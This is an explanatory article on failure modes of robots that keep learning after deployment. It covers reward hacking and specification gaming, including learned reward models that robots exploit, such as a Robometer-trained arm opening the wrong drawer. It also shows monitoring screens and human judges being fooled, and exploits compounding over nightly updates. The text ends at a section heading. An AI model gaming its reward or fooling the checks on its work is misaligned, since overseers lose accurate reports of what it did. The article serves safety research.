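# How robots that keep learning in the physical world can fail

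## Robots that keep learning, and the usual examples of a misspecified objective

Continual learning in robotics is learning that continues while the robot is in use, with no final training phase. Engineers program or train most of today's robots, test them, and then keep their behaviour fixed until someone replaces it. Since about 2025, though, a handful of companies have shown robots that improve at packing boxes, folding clothes or stocking shelves by learning from their own attempts and from corrections by people nearby.

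When a learning machine misbehaves, the usual explanation is that its designers misspecified the objective. They gave it a target that differs from what they want, and it became very good at hitting that target. Researchers developed this explanation mostly through video games, simulations and thought experiments. A robot that learns in a kitchen or on a factory line differs from those cases in several ways, and the explanation may not cover everything that can go wrong there.

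### Learning from reward

Suppose designers want a household robot to tidy a kitchen and carry used cups from the table to the sink. Movements programmed by hand would fail when the robot encountered an unfamiliar mug, so the designers use reinforcement learning. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2019) defines this as training an agent to act in an environment so as to maximise its expected total reward.

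The *state* is the full situation at a given moment, including where the cups stand, how full they are, where the robot's arm is and who is in the room. The robot senses only part of it, through camera images and joint readings. An *action* is a small movement of the arm, gripper or wheels. The *reward* is a number that the designers intend as a measure of how well the task is done. Here it might be 1 if the cup ends up in the sink and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into actions, and learning changes the policy to increase the reward.

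A reward that comes only at the end makes it hard to assign credit to earlier actions. A cup may slip over the sink because of a bad grip twenty seconds earlier. Many methods therefore also learn a value estimate, which is the total reward to expect from this point on, with later reward counting slightly less. The estimate for each moment should equal the reward at that moment plus γ times the estimate for the next moment, where γ is a number just below 1. Repeatedly adjusting the estimates to fit this rule over many recorded attempts carries the effect of the final success or failure back to earlier moments, until the estimate drops as soon as the gripper closes badly on the rim.

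The robot's estimates are reliable only for actions it has tried. To find a better grip, it must try grips whose results are uncertain, which is called *exploration*, and it will break some cups in the process.

Now suppose the designers give the reward whenever the camera shows no cups on the table. Sweeping the cups onto the floor earns as much reward as carrying them and takes less time. A robot that sweeps them off for this reason is *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward without achieving the result the designers wanted the reward to measure. If the robot carries the cups properly but knocks over and breaks a vase on its way, the broken vase is a *side effect*, an unwanted change to the surroundings that the task does not require and the reward does not count.

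### Where the learning happens

Lesort and colleagues define continual learning as learning in which the learner receives its data piece by piece, never has all of it at once, and should pick up new skills without losing old ones. A robot can learn continually in at least three ways.

A robot that keeps learning can update its own policy while it works. If the cup carrier drops two heavy mugs in the morning, its grip may have changed by noon. AgiBot, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, has tried something close to this on a pilot production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. According to company figures in The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), the system learned new assembly skills on the factory floor in tens of minutes and had a 100% completion rate over extended operation.

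Many robots can also pool their experience to update one shared policy, which is called *fleet learning*. A central computer trains the policy on recordings from all the robots and periodically sends them the new version, so the cup-carrying robot may change its grip because of mugs that only other robots have held.

A robot can also learn by adding to a memory while its network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, survey several systems that do this. One, called LYRA, turns a person's corrections into program code that later tasks can reuse. Another, ViReSkill, diagnoses a failure from images and stores the repaired program. Han and colleagues note that some causes of failure are easier to find after an edit of this kind than after a change spread through a network's weights. They count a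 change as a lasting gain only if it survives the *reset*, the return of robot and scene to a starting state between attempts, and carries over into later, independent attempts. A robot that tightens its hold on a slipping cup but keeps no record of doing so has adapted only within a task.

### Learning While Deploying

The best-documented example of the fleet form is *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly at AgiBot, ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks at once. Four were grocery jobs, such as restocking a freezer or putting back a misplaced item. The other four took three to five minutes each: brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail, and packing shoes into a box. All the robots shared one policy, a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that maps images and an instruction to robot movements.

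Training had three stages. The network first learned to imitate 336.6 hours of human demonstrations, reaching an average score of 0.76. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 0.88, using 652.5 hours of stored data consisting of those demonstrations, attempts by earlier policies, and recordings in which operators deliberately explored ways of failing. About a third of this data showed failures. In the last stage, the robots worked for four hours and gathered about 60 robot-hours of new experience while the learner kept training and sending out new versions of the policy, and the score reached 0.95. Reinforcement learning from stored data therefore raised the average score more than learning on the job did, although the two gains were about equal on the long tasks (0.68 to 0.79, then to 0.91).

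The reward was as sparse as a reward can be: 1 if an attempt ended in success, 0 in every other case. To get from that single number to better movements, the learner trains a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given one-second burst of movement in a given situation. A further network predicts the whole spread of the critic's estimates over the movements on record for that situation. The critic's training target is then

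target = reward during the burst + γ³⁰ × (a high quantile of the spread at the next situation),

where 30 is the number of time steps in one second. Taking a value from the upper part of the spread keeps rare successes from vanishing into an average. The system picks a lower quantile where the spread is wide, as a guard against wishful estimates. When Wang and colleagues swapped this for a single-number estimate, the long tasks reached only 0.78. The policy then shifts towards movements that the critic rates highly, with a mathematical tether to the original imitation policy so that it doesn't wander too far.

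The discount γ was 0.9999 per time step. A five-minute task has 9,000 steps, so a success at the end is worth about 0.41 at the start; for a three-minute task, it is worth about 0.58. This favors finishing sooner, and the trained policy cut the average time on long tasks by 23.75 seconds. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fewer hesitations and retries, which is probably right. But the reward does not penalize a hard knock against the counter if the attempt still succeeds.

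The headline figure of 95% also needs careful reading, because it is a success rate for the grocery tasks but an average score for the long tasks. Human judges scored each of the five to eight sub-steps in a long task as 1, 0.5 for a minor flaw or a single retry, or 0, and averaged the results. A six-step tea service with one retry scores 0.92. An average of 0.91 on the long tasks could therefore mean that nearly every run had a minor flaw, or that most runs were perfect and a few failed badly.

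People stood by during the four hours and took over when an attempt needed correcting. The training data included these *interventions*, which are moments when a person stops, corrects or takes over from the robot while it acts, along with everything else. Wang and colleagues list among the limitations that their framework "does not explicitly model execution safety", and they leave safety-aware learning and control to future work.

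### What other developers have put to work

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) reports on a still larger fleet, with up to 96 AgiBot robots and five tasks, including folding T-shirts and packing a phone with its accessories. The method takes up to three seconds of recording from just before a failure, finds the most similar stretches in the fleet's successful runs, and trains the shared policy more heavily on those. Final success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% on two robots that had contributed no training data. The rate for phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The policies beat human operators controlling the same robots remotely on all five tasks, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Before this stage, the policy had learned from human demonstrations and corrections. During this stage, people supplied no further actions to copy, but they still labelled every attempt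 as a success or a failure and reset the scene afterwards.

*π*0.6* (2025), a post by the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, compares its method to how a person learns to assemble boxes, through instruction, then coaching, then practice. The *π*0.6* (2025) paper reports that the resulting policy folds laundry in real homes and makes espresso on a professional machine, and that the training more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Physical Intelligence has also published a partner's account of robots packing customer orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. That figure doesn't show that the robots were learning on the job, because a policy can work for months without learning anything.

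Reimagine Robotics, a smaller firm founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's applied robotics team, has its customers' staff teach the robots. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes workers who show the robot a task, watch it try, and correct it on the spot. At one site the robots tend 3D printers overnight, and at another they take apart used hard drives.

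Robots that keep learning on the job are still a small part of the industry. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AgiBot had produced 15,000 humanoid robots by June 2026, and the 96-robot fleet would be less than one per cent of that. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, says in Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* that one reason is that robots have to be useful before anyone will deploy them, and making them useful already takes a great deal of data. Some researchers doubt that learning on the job will matter much. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards.

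However, robots' experience on the job seems to be unusually good training data. With an earlier system called SOP, AgiBot got roughly a 30% improvement from three hours of the robots' own experience, compared with about 4% from another 80 hours of expert demonstrations. If that ratio holds elsewhere, companies have a strong commercial reason to let robots keep learning after delivery, whatever the risks.

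### The boat and the cleaning robot

The examples that shaped thinking about such risks are older, and most of them come from software. In the best-known one, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit them. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

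*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists around 60 similar cases. In one, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's underside. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a thought experiment about a machine that tidies an office with ordinary tools. It might knock over a vase to finish faster. If it is rewarded for an office free of visible mess, it might cover the mess up or disable its own cameras. While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket.

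The mop example illustrates a different kind of failure from the vase and the cameras. Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by where in the process things went wrong, and they call an objective wrong only if maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The boat's objective is wrong in this sense, since more training would only make it better at circling. But a robot that already knew about sockets would keep its mop away from them, so its designers might have written down exactly the right objective. Asking whether the harm would remain if the robot had learned everything perfectly separates the two kinds of failure fairly clearly, and the same question can be asked of real machines.

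### Five assumptions

The setting of the standard examples is harder to carry over because it usually depends on five assumptions, none of which is guaranteed for a robot working in a kitchen.

In the usual examples, the program computes the reward from the true state of the world. The game CoastRunners, for instance, keeps score accurately. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated test worlds, also computes a second, separate score, which drops by 5 or 10 points when the agent pushes a box somewhere it can't get it out again. In a real kitchen, a person or a program has to judge whether the cup is in the sink from a camera image or a glance across the room, and can get it wrong. Outside a simulator, the agent can also affect the reward, which is a file on a computer or a preference in a person's head. Krakovna and colleagues say designers commonly assume that the agent's actions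 can't affect the specification.

Traditional reinforcement learning, as Lesort and colleagues describe it, models a world with fixed dynamics and with states that can recur without limit. A game can be restarted with a key press, but a broken cup stays broken, and in the 96-robot experiment paid operators had to return the scene to its starting state. Robots' bodies also change. Gripper pads wear smooth and joints loosen, so the same command has a different effect a month later. *Non-stationarity* is the general name for change over time in how the world or the robot's body responds to the same action. During the 96-robot experiment, some robot in the fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average, or about one fault per robot every 35 hours.

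The surroundings in these examples also don't adapt to the agent. The targets in the lagoon reappear on schedule whatever the boat does. People in a kitchen, however, adapt to a robot by starting to put their cups where it can reach them, stepping in when it hesitates, or learning to keep out of its way.

Finally, the usual examples concern a policy that has finished training, so the trained boat's behavior no longer changes. Learning While Deploying sends its robots a new policy every 50 training steps, so a policy that was checked for safety in the morning may have been replaced by the afternoon. But the researchers stopped the learning after four hours and scored the resulting policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also scored its policies after learning had stopped. Neither experiment followed a robot through months of uninterrupted learning.

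Misspecification can explain some of these failures, since a proper objective would penalize broken cups, worn grippers and making people dodge. But even a complete set of penalties doesn't let a robot predict which cups will break, and it doesn't stop a grip learned last week from getting worse while the robot practises something else. Researchers would have to study those failures on real machines.

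### The Berkeley proposal

Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, two professors at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed to do that in 2017. Levine and Dragan, in *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, start from the worry about misspecified objectives and offer what they call a plausible argument that it gets worse with scale: as the environment becomes more complex, the number of ways to misread a simple hand-written reward grows exponentially. If so, experiments in simple environments will miss most of the trouble. Their four questions, in paraphrase, were these:

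1. How far can current and near-future learning algorithms abuse or misinterpret simple hand-written instructions when a robot keeps learning in the real world?
2. Which other problems, beyond those in the AI safety literature, appear when self-improving robots deal with real environments over a long time?
3. How well do existing remedies work, such as having the robot estimate its own uncertainty or infer the reward from human behaviour, and what new ones would give people effective oversight?
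4. How visible are the problems, and are there simple signs by which to detect them?

For the first question, the proposal described tests in which a robot could earn its reward without doing what people wanted. In one, a mobile robot would have to deliver a container of liquid, and emptying the container first would make the delivery easier but useless. As in the boat example, the fault is in the reward. Even a robot with perfect knowledge would pour the liquid out, because it is rewarded for delivering the container. Open-ended studies would come later, with robots learning continuously and perhaps among people. The proposal also included plans to study whether robots learn to get round human oversight, and it mentioned a grasping robot from Levine's earlier work that had come to prefer rubber erasers because of the data it had collected, not because of an error in its reward.

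The standard examples can't answer the second question, but the grant allowed for work on it. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* records two gifts in October 2017, totaling $1,450,016, for four years of work. Levine and Dragan would each give about a fifth of their time, with help from four graduate students. They planned to start with misspecified objectives in robots but were free to change their focus. The grant page links to the proposal but to no later papers, so it doesn't show how much of the plan Levine and Dragan carried out or what they found. It also lists a separate gift of $775,000 to Dragan's InterACT Laboratory.

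## Exploiting errors in how success is measured

The delivery robot in Levine and Dragan's proposal would pour out the liquid it is carrying because it is rewarded only for delivering the container. Designers can correct a fault like that by rewriting the reward once somebody notices it. The problem is harder when the reward specifies the right outcome but the robot's cameras, joint sensors or human judges misreport whether it has happened. Both cases fit the exact definition of reward hacking, but they need different fixes.

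### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, the reward that the robot receives in training. Let J_true(π) be the total true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_proxy(π) the total proxy reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

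J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then looks like progress on the proxy and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true value of 1, but the proxy scores the attic as 1 and the other two rooms as 0. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (1 against 0), although its true value is lower (1 against 2), so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy scores the attic and the bedroom as 1 each but the kitchen as 0, the robot may never clean the kitchen, but no change that raises its proxy score reduces the number of clean rooms.

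A reward that ignores differences in value can also fail. Giving the same reward of 1 for each room is safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot gets more reward for a less valuable job: 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen. Roughly, a designer can safely leave details out of the reward if together they matter no more than any single detail it includes.

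Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards makes every policy equally good. Almost any practical reward is therefore hackable, though a given robot may never find a policy that exploits it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the same comparison to a single update, which induces reward hacking if it raises the total proxy reward but lowers the total true reward. This suits a robot that keeps learning, because engineers can compare each new policy with the last.

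### A right objective, wrongly sensed

The cleaning robot's proxy is defined incorrectly, but the cup-carrying robot's reward of 1 when the cup is in the sink is exactly what its designers want. However, if a cup held in front of the sink looks the same on camera as a cup in it, the robot can earn the reward without letting go. The true reward depends on where the cup is, while the proxy depends on the camera image, and the condition for hacking is the same as before.

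Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with sensors as a special case of reward hacking. They point out that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering, provided the effects of tampering show up in the state. On a physical robot, these effects may not show up in anything the judge can observe.

Amodei and colleagues' test is whether the harm would remain after perfect learning. Here, that depends on whether the policy or the judge learns perfectly. A perfect policy would exploit the misleading image more reliably, but a perfect judge would no longer misread it. So the designers' request may be exactly right, and rewriting it may not help.

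In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey roughly 150 methods of scoring robot behaviour and group them by whether the verdict comes from a person, a rule written in advance, a trained network, or signals inside the policy, such as its uncertainty. They find that verdicts become less credible as they become easier to obtain, earlier and more frequent. A computer can easily check a proof or test a program, but to find out whether a towel is properly folded, a robot has to rely on imperfect sensors or ask someone. A rule such as "the drawer is 54 mm open" is exact in a simulator, but on a real cabinet it is only as accurate as the position sensor fitted to the drawer.

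In one of the first physical cases, in 2004, Peter Vamplew rewarded a Lego Mindstorms robot for staying on a marked path. None of its three actions let it stand still, so Vamplew expected it to follow the path. But alternating two of the actions moved the robot slowly backwards in a zigzag, and it learned to go back and forth along the first straight stretch. The robot's sensors could not measure how far along the path it was, so Vamplew could not reward progress directly and instead added a reward for moving forward.

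In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on rewards learned from people's judgements of short video clips. One robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The objective was right, but the judges saw the scene from only one angle.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, encountered both kinds of fault on a real Sawyer arm. They wanted it to drape a cloth over a box, but they used the wrong reward, which was for bringing its gripper to the right position. The arm moved there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped.

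They also trained a *classifier*, a network that estimates from an image the probability that the task has succeeded, and used the logarithm of that probability as the reward. When the classifier stayed fixed during training, the arm failed all ten trials on each of three tasks: draping the cloth, pushing a mug onto a coaster and putting a book on a shelf. Singh and colleagues explain that a policy can reach situations unlike any in the classifier's training data, where the classifier mistakenly gives it a high score. This exploitation is a more likely explanation for the failures than a reward that gave too little guidance, because their full method, which kept correcting the classifier during training, succeeded in 100% of trials on all three tasks.

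### General-purpose reward models

A classifier like this needs new examples for every task. A *reward model*, in the newer sense, is a trained network that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and an instruction, ideally for any task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to grade videos from 1 to 5. Most robot recordings show successes, so the team made failure examples by pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction or cutting the videos short. On 2,831 test videos, the larger model, RoboReward-8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models.

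Lee and colleagues also found in simulation that more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings is an effective guide to how well training will go. On a real robot arm, training with RoboReward-8B raised the success rate from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, success reached 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the ten-point gap on the drawer task is a difference of only two trials.

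*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns both to estimate progress and to pick the better of two videos. Comparing videos lets it learn from failed attempts that nobody has graded. An arm trained directly on a physical robot using Robometer's scores went from 20% to 85% success in at most 45 minutes. With the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55%. Liang and colleagues traced the difference to RoboReward often giving its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, so training reinforced that mistake.

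Robots can exploit general-purpose models much more severely. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) had robots learn 40 mostly simulated tasks, starting from random movements. They compared *perceived success*, the progress that the reward model reported, with true success. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, supplied the reward, most failures combined high perceived success with low true success. With the researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, robots reached at least 50% true success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5. When robots trained with SOLE-R1 failed, it was more often because the rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from.

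Schroeder and colleagues found three kinds of error across all the models. The models missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects, and gave credit when an object was merely close to its goal or lined up with it. When they trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on expert recordings, reward hacking increased substantially, which suggests that a reward model needs training on many failures to recognise one.

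The wording of the instruction can also affect the reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how rewording the instruction can give the same recording contradictory rewards. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that models often detect success too early, and uses a few demonstrations to search for an instruction that makes the verdicts more accurate. This helps when the wording causes the error, but it was not the cause in the best-documented case of this kind of hacking.

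### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It was a *wrong-object failure* if the middle drawer ended less open than that and the upper drawer had opened more than 20 mm further. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a similar decoy cube alone.

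The starting policy for the drawer task had been trained on demonstrations and had never received a learned reward. Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts. In some runs, Robometer received eight video frames and the instruction after each attempt, and its estimated probability of success became the reward. Other runs used RoboReward-8B instead. Control runs based the reward on the true opening of the middle drawer, read from the simulator, and used the same starting policy, learning method and number of attempts.

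Three of the Robometer-trained policies and three of the control policies then ran on a real Franka arm in front of a full-size replica of the cabinet. The policies learned only in simulation, not on the arm. Each real-arm figure below comes from 120 trials.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
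| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Success rose under every reward, but wrong-object failures rose sharply only under learned rewards. On the real arm, these failures nearly tripled after Robometer training. Their rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Robometer policies than for control policies, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The size of that difference is uncertain, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 9 to 11 times in 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 times for each control policy.

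Robometer's scores barely separated successes from wrong-object failures, but an engineer who tested it beforehand with the usual measure would have found it accurate. That measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, and random scoring would give .5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850, but it was only .539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

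The high overall figure comes from the mixture of failures. Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were of other kinds, mostly attempts that achieved little. Robometer separated those 352 from successes with an AUROC of .914, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850.

A policy's reward model looks better the more often the policy fails in obvious ways. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy predicts training results, but this can be true on average and still not hold for the one kind of mistake that matters.

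Luo and colleagues exposed the fault by rescoring the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every score fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (.75) than those that had opened the top one (.60). Robometer's score therefore depended on the kind of task and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named, even though the objective was already correct as worded.

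Whether this is reward hacking depends on how bad a wrong opening is compared with a success. If only success counts, training improved the policy, and the change was not hacking by Opryshko and colleagues' definition. On the real arm, successes rose by 6.7 points and wrong openings by 15.8. If a success scores 1 and a wrong opening scores −c, the policy therefore became worse overall when c is above about 0.42. For a drawer of medicines, c could be far higher.

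Skalse and colleagues' condition holds even when only success counts. Over eight simulated runs with each reward, policies trained with Robometer's reward had an average Robometer score .056 higher than the control policies, but their success rate was 4.5 points lower.

### Why successes and mistakes rise together

Many learning methods increase the reward while keeping the new policy close to the old one. Formally, they maximise the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved, where a large β keeps it close. The best solution to this problem has a simple form:

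new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency × exp(score/β).

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and dividing by the total makes the new frequencies add up to 100%.

The starting policy's simulated outcomes are 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong drawers and 68.7% other failures. If the reward model scores these outcomes .8, .75 and .2 (invented numbers) and β is .5, the factors exp(score/β) are 4.95, 4.48 and 1.49. Multiplying each share by its factor gives .852, .632 and 1.025, which add up to 2.509. Dividing by this total gives new shares of about 34% successes, 25% wrong drawers and 41% other failures.

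In this example, attempts that open the wrong drawer become almost twice as common, even though they score lower than successes. To become more common, they only need to score above the average for all attempts, which is .38, and they score .75. Training replaces attempts that achieve little with attempts that look like progress, such as opening the wrong drawer.

This gives engineers a test they can run before any training, and Luo and colleagues used it on the stacking task. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so any decoy it stacked took the place of the target, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for stacking each cube. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one position, so Luo and colleagues predicted trouble only when the decoy stood there. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

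The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. That is a strong record, although all nine studies used the same two tasks. The formula is also only approximate for full training, which can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

Optimising the reward more strongly can lower the success rate. For another starting policy on the drawer task, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher than successes on average (.70 against .63). Luo and colleagues trained from this policy in a more restricted way, letting the learner choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random input to the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while attempts on the wrong drawer rose from 8 to 54. An engineer would notice such a drop, but the damage is easier to miss when optimisation is weaker and successes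 are still rising.

### Remedies and what they cost

Luo and colleagues' repair changes the video before the reward model scores it. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started and renders the frames again. An arm that has opened only the upper drawer then appears to have opened nothing. With this re-rendered reward, simulated success reached 31.3% and wrong-object failures stayed at 16.0%, about the same as with a reward based on the true drawer opening. On the real arm, success was 18.3% and wrong-object failures were 10.8%. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the improvement came from putting the objects back.

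The repair needs no human labels, but it requires a simulator that tracks the position of every object, which a robot learning in a real kitchen doesn't have. It also hides the robot's effects on other objects, including harm that a good reward should count (the next section covers side effects). Training with a cruder rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved more than 1 mm, cut successes to 25 out of 512. Of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts, 85 had moved another drawer that far, so the rule would have cancelled their reward.

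A real robot can ask people instead. In Singh and colleagues' method, the robot regularly picks the image that its classifier has rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and asks a person whether it is one. Training moves the policy towards high scores, so the errors it can exploit are failures with high scores, which these *active queries* target. Asking about uncertain images worked less well. The full method also treats the images that the policy produces as examples of failure. It failed on the mug task without the questions and on the book task without those extra examples.

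The three tasks took 25, 50 and 75 answers, on top of 80 example images of success for each. Training took 90 minutes to 4 hours, so somebody had to answer about every two to five minutes. That is little work for one skill in a laboratory, but a lot for a fleet that keeps learning new ones. The person sees only a still image from the robot's camera, so a hand that blocks the view could fool them too.

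*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that asks a person for feedback before the robot acts. The system learns a model of how the world responds to actions and uses it to generate hypothetical behaviours for the person to label. Some are chosen because the reward model scores them as highly as possible, so the person can catch reward hacking before it happens. Others are chosen because they look dangerous, unfamiliar or hard to score. In a simple navigation task, the system's agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time.

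Those tests used simulated people, the navigation task and a car-racing video game. For a robot, the invented videos would have to show accurately how cloth folds and a cup slips, or people would be labelling things that can't happen. Reddy and colleagues also collected most of the data for their world model through random actions, which a robot among breakable objects can't safely take.

Another option is to measure the result with a panel of judges whose scores are never used in training, so the policy isn't trained to exploit their particular mistakes. The judges can still share mistakes with the model that supplies the reward. On the drawer task, RoboReward-8B gave wrong-object failures and successes the same average score, .95, so it would not have helped check a policy trained on Robometer. Schroeder and colleagues likewise found the same types of error in every model they examined.

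A useful panel would therefore need not only different networks but also different sources of information, such as a second camera, a position sensor on the drawer, or a person who walks over and looks. None of these experiments tested such a panel on a robot that keeps learning. Luo and colleagues got the extra information from the simulator's own measurements, which are not available in a real kitchen.

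### What continual updating adds

Small exploits have time to grow if a robot never stops learning, whereas a laboratory training run ends and somebody then evaluates the policy. In Luo and colleagues' runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 percentage points after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training, while success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points.

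The formula shows how cautious updates can add up. Suppose an operator retrains a fleet every night and keeps each new policy close to the previous night's. Each night multiplies the frequencies by exp(score/β) again, so n nights have the same effect as a single night with β divided by n. Swap the two invented scores, so that the wrong drawer gets .8 and a success .75, and keep β at .5. Starting from 17% successes and 14% wrong drawers, the shares become:

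- after 1 night, 31% and 28%;
- after 3 nights, 44% and 49%;
- after 10 nights, 31% and 69%.

For three nights, the success rate alone would show no sign of a problem. The example assumes that the reward model never changes and that every night's training reaches the best solution, so the exact timing means little. Keeping every new policy close to one fixed original, as Wang and colleagues did, limits this compounding but also limits how far the robots can improve.

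The pre-training test goes out of date in the same way. It needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts by the policy that is about to learn, and every update to a robot that keeps learning produces a new policy. Wang and colleagues' fleet received new policies far too often for anyone to repeat the test each time. Singh and colleagues' results show that correcting the reward model during use can help, but people's feedback may shift as the robot's behaviour changes.

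Opryshko and colleagues build a check into the learning process. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, their system trains two temporary copies of the learner, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies using the learner's current estimates of reward and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, this kept performance close to that of an agent trained on the true reward.

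Each check requires two extra rounds of training and a set of simulated trials. The method also needs initial data without reward hacking, so that the learner's first estimates are sound. In the drawer task, 14.1% of the starting policy's attempts already opened the wrong drawer, and Robometer gave them high scores. A learner that began with those data would probably assign a high value to opening the wrong drawer from the start, and the check would accept more such attempts.

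How many failures a rising success rate can hide depends mostly on who measures it. If an independent judge finds that 95% of attempts succeed, at most 5% can be wrong-object failures. Robometer training reached 27% success in simulation, so up to 73% of attempts could be wrong-object failures.

If the reward model also reports the success rate, its errors can make a robot appear to improve while it fails more often. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In Luo and colleagues' restricted drawer runs, 89% of wrong-object failures exceeded that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes. A monitoring screen that used the same threshold would show a rising success rate as the robot opened the wrong drawer more often.

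Even a correct success count doesn't show everything the robot did. After Robometer training, the share of simulated attempts that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open rose by 15.7 percentage points. About 5 of those points came from attempts that counted as successes because the arm had also opened the middle drawer. The success-or-failure labels that people gave in the 96-robot AgiBot experiment are more trustworthy than a reward model's judgments, but they can't show that one kind of failure is replacing another unless someone also records which object the robot moved.

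## Side effects on the surroundings

Suppose a robot opens the right drawer, and an accurate judge confirms it, but the arm knocks a glass off the counter while doing so. The broken glass is a side effect. The designers got the result they wanted, unlike in reward hacking, but the reward didn't account for the damage, so a better judge of success wouldn't help.

Side effects and reward hacking overlap. If the shortest way to the sink runs through a vase, breaking it saves time and earns more reward for a worse result, which is hacking by Skalse and colleagues' definition. But if a route past the vase is just as short, both routes earn the same reward, and the robot may break the vase even though it gains nothing by doing so.

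### Compared with what?

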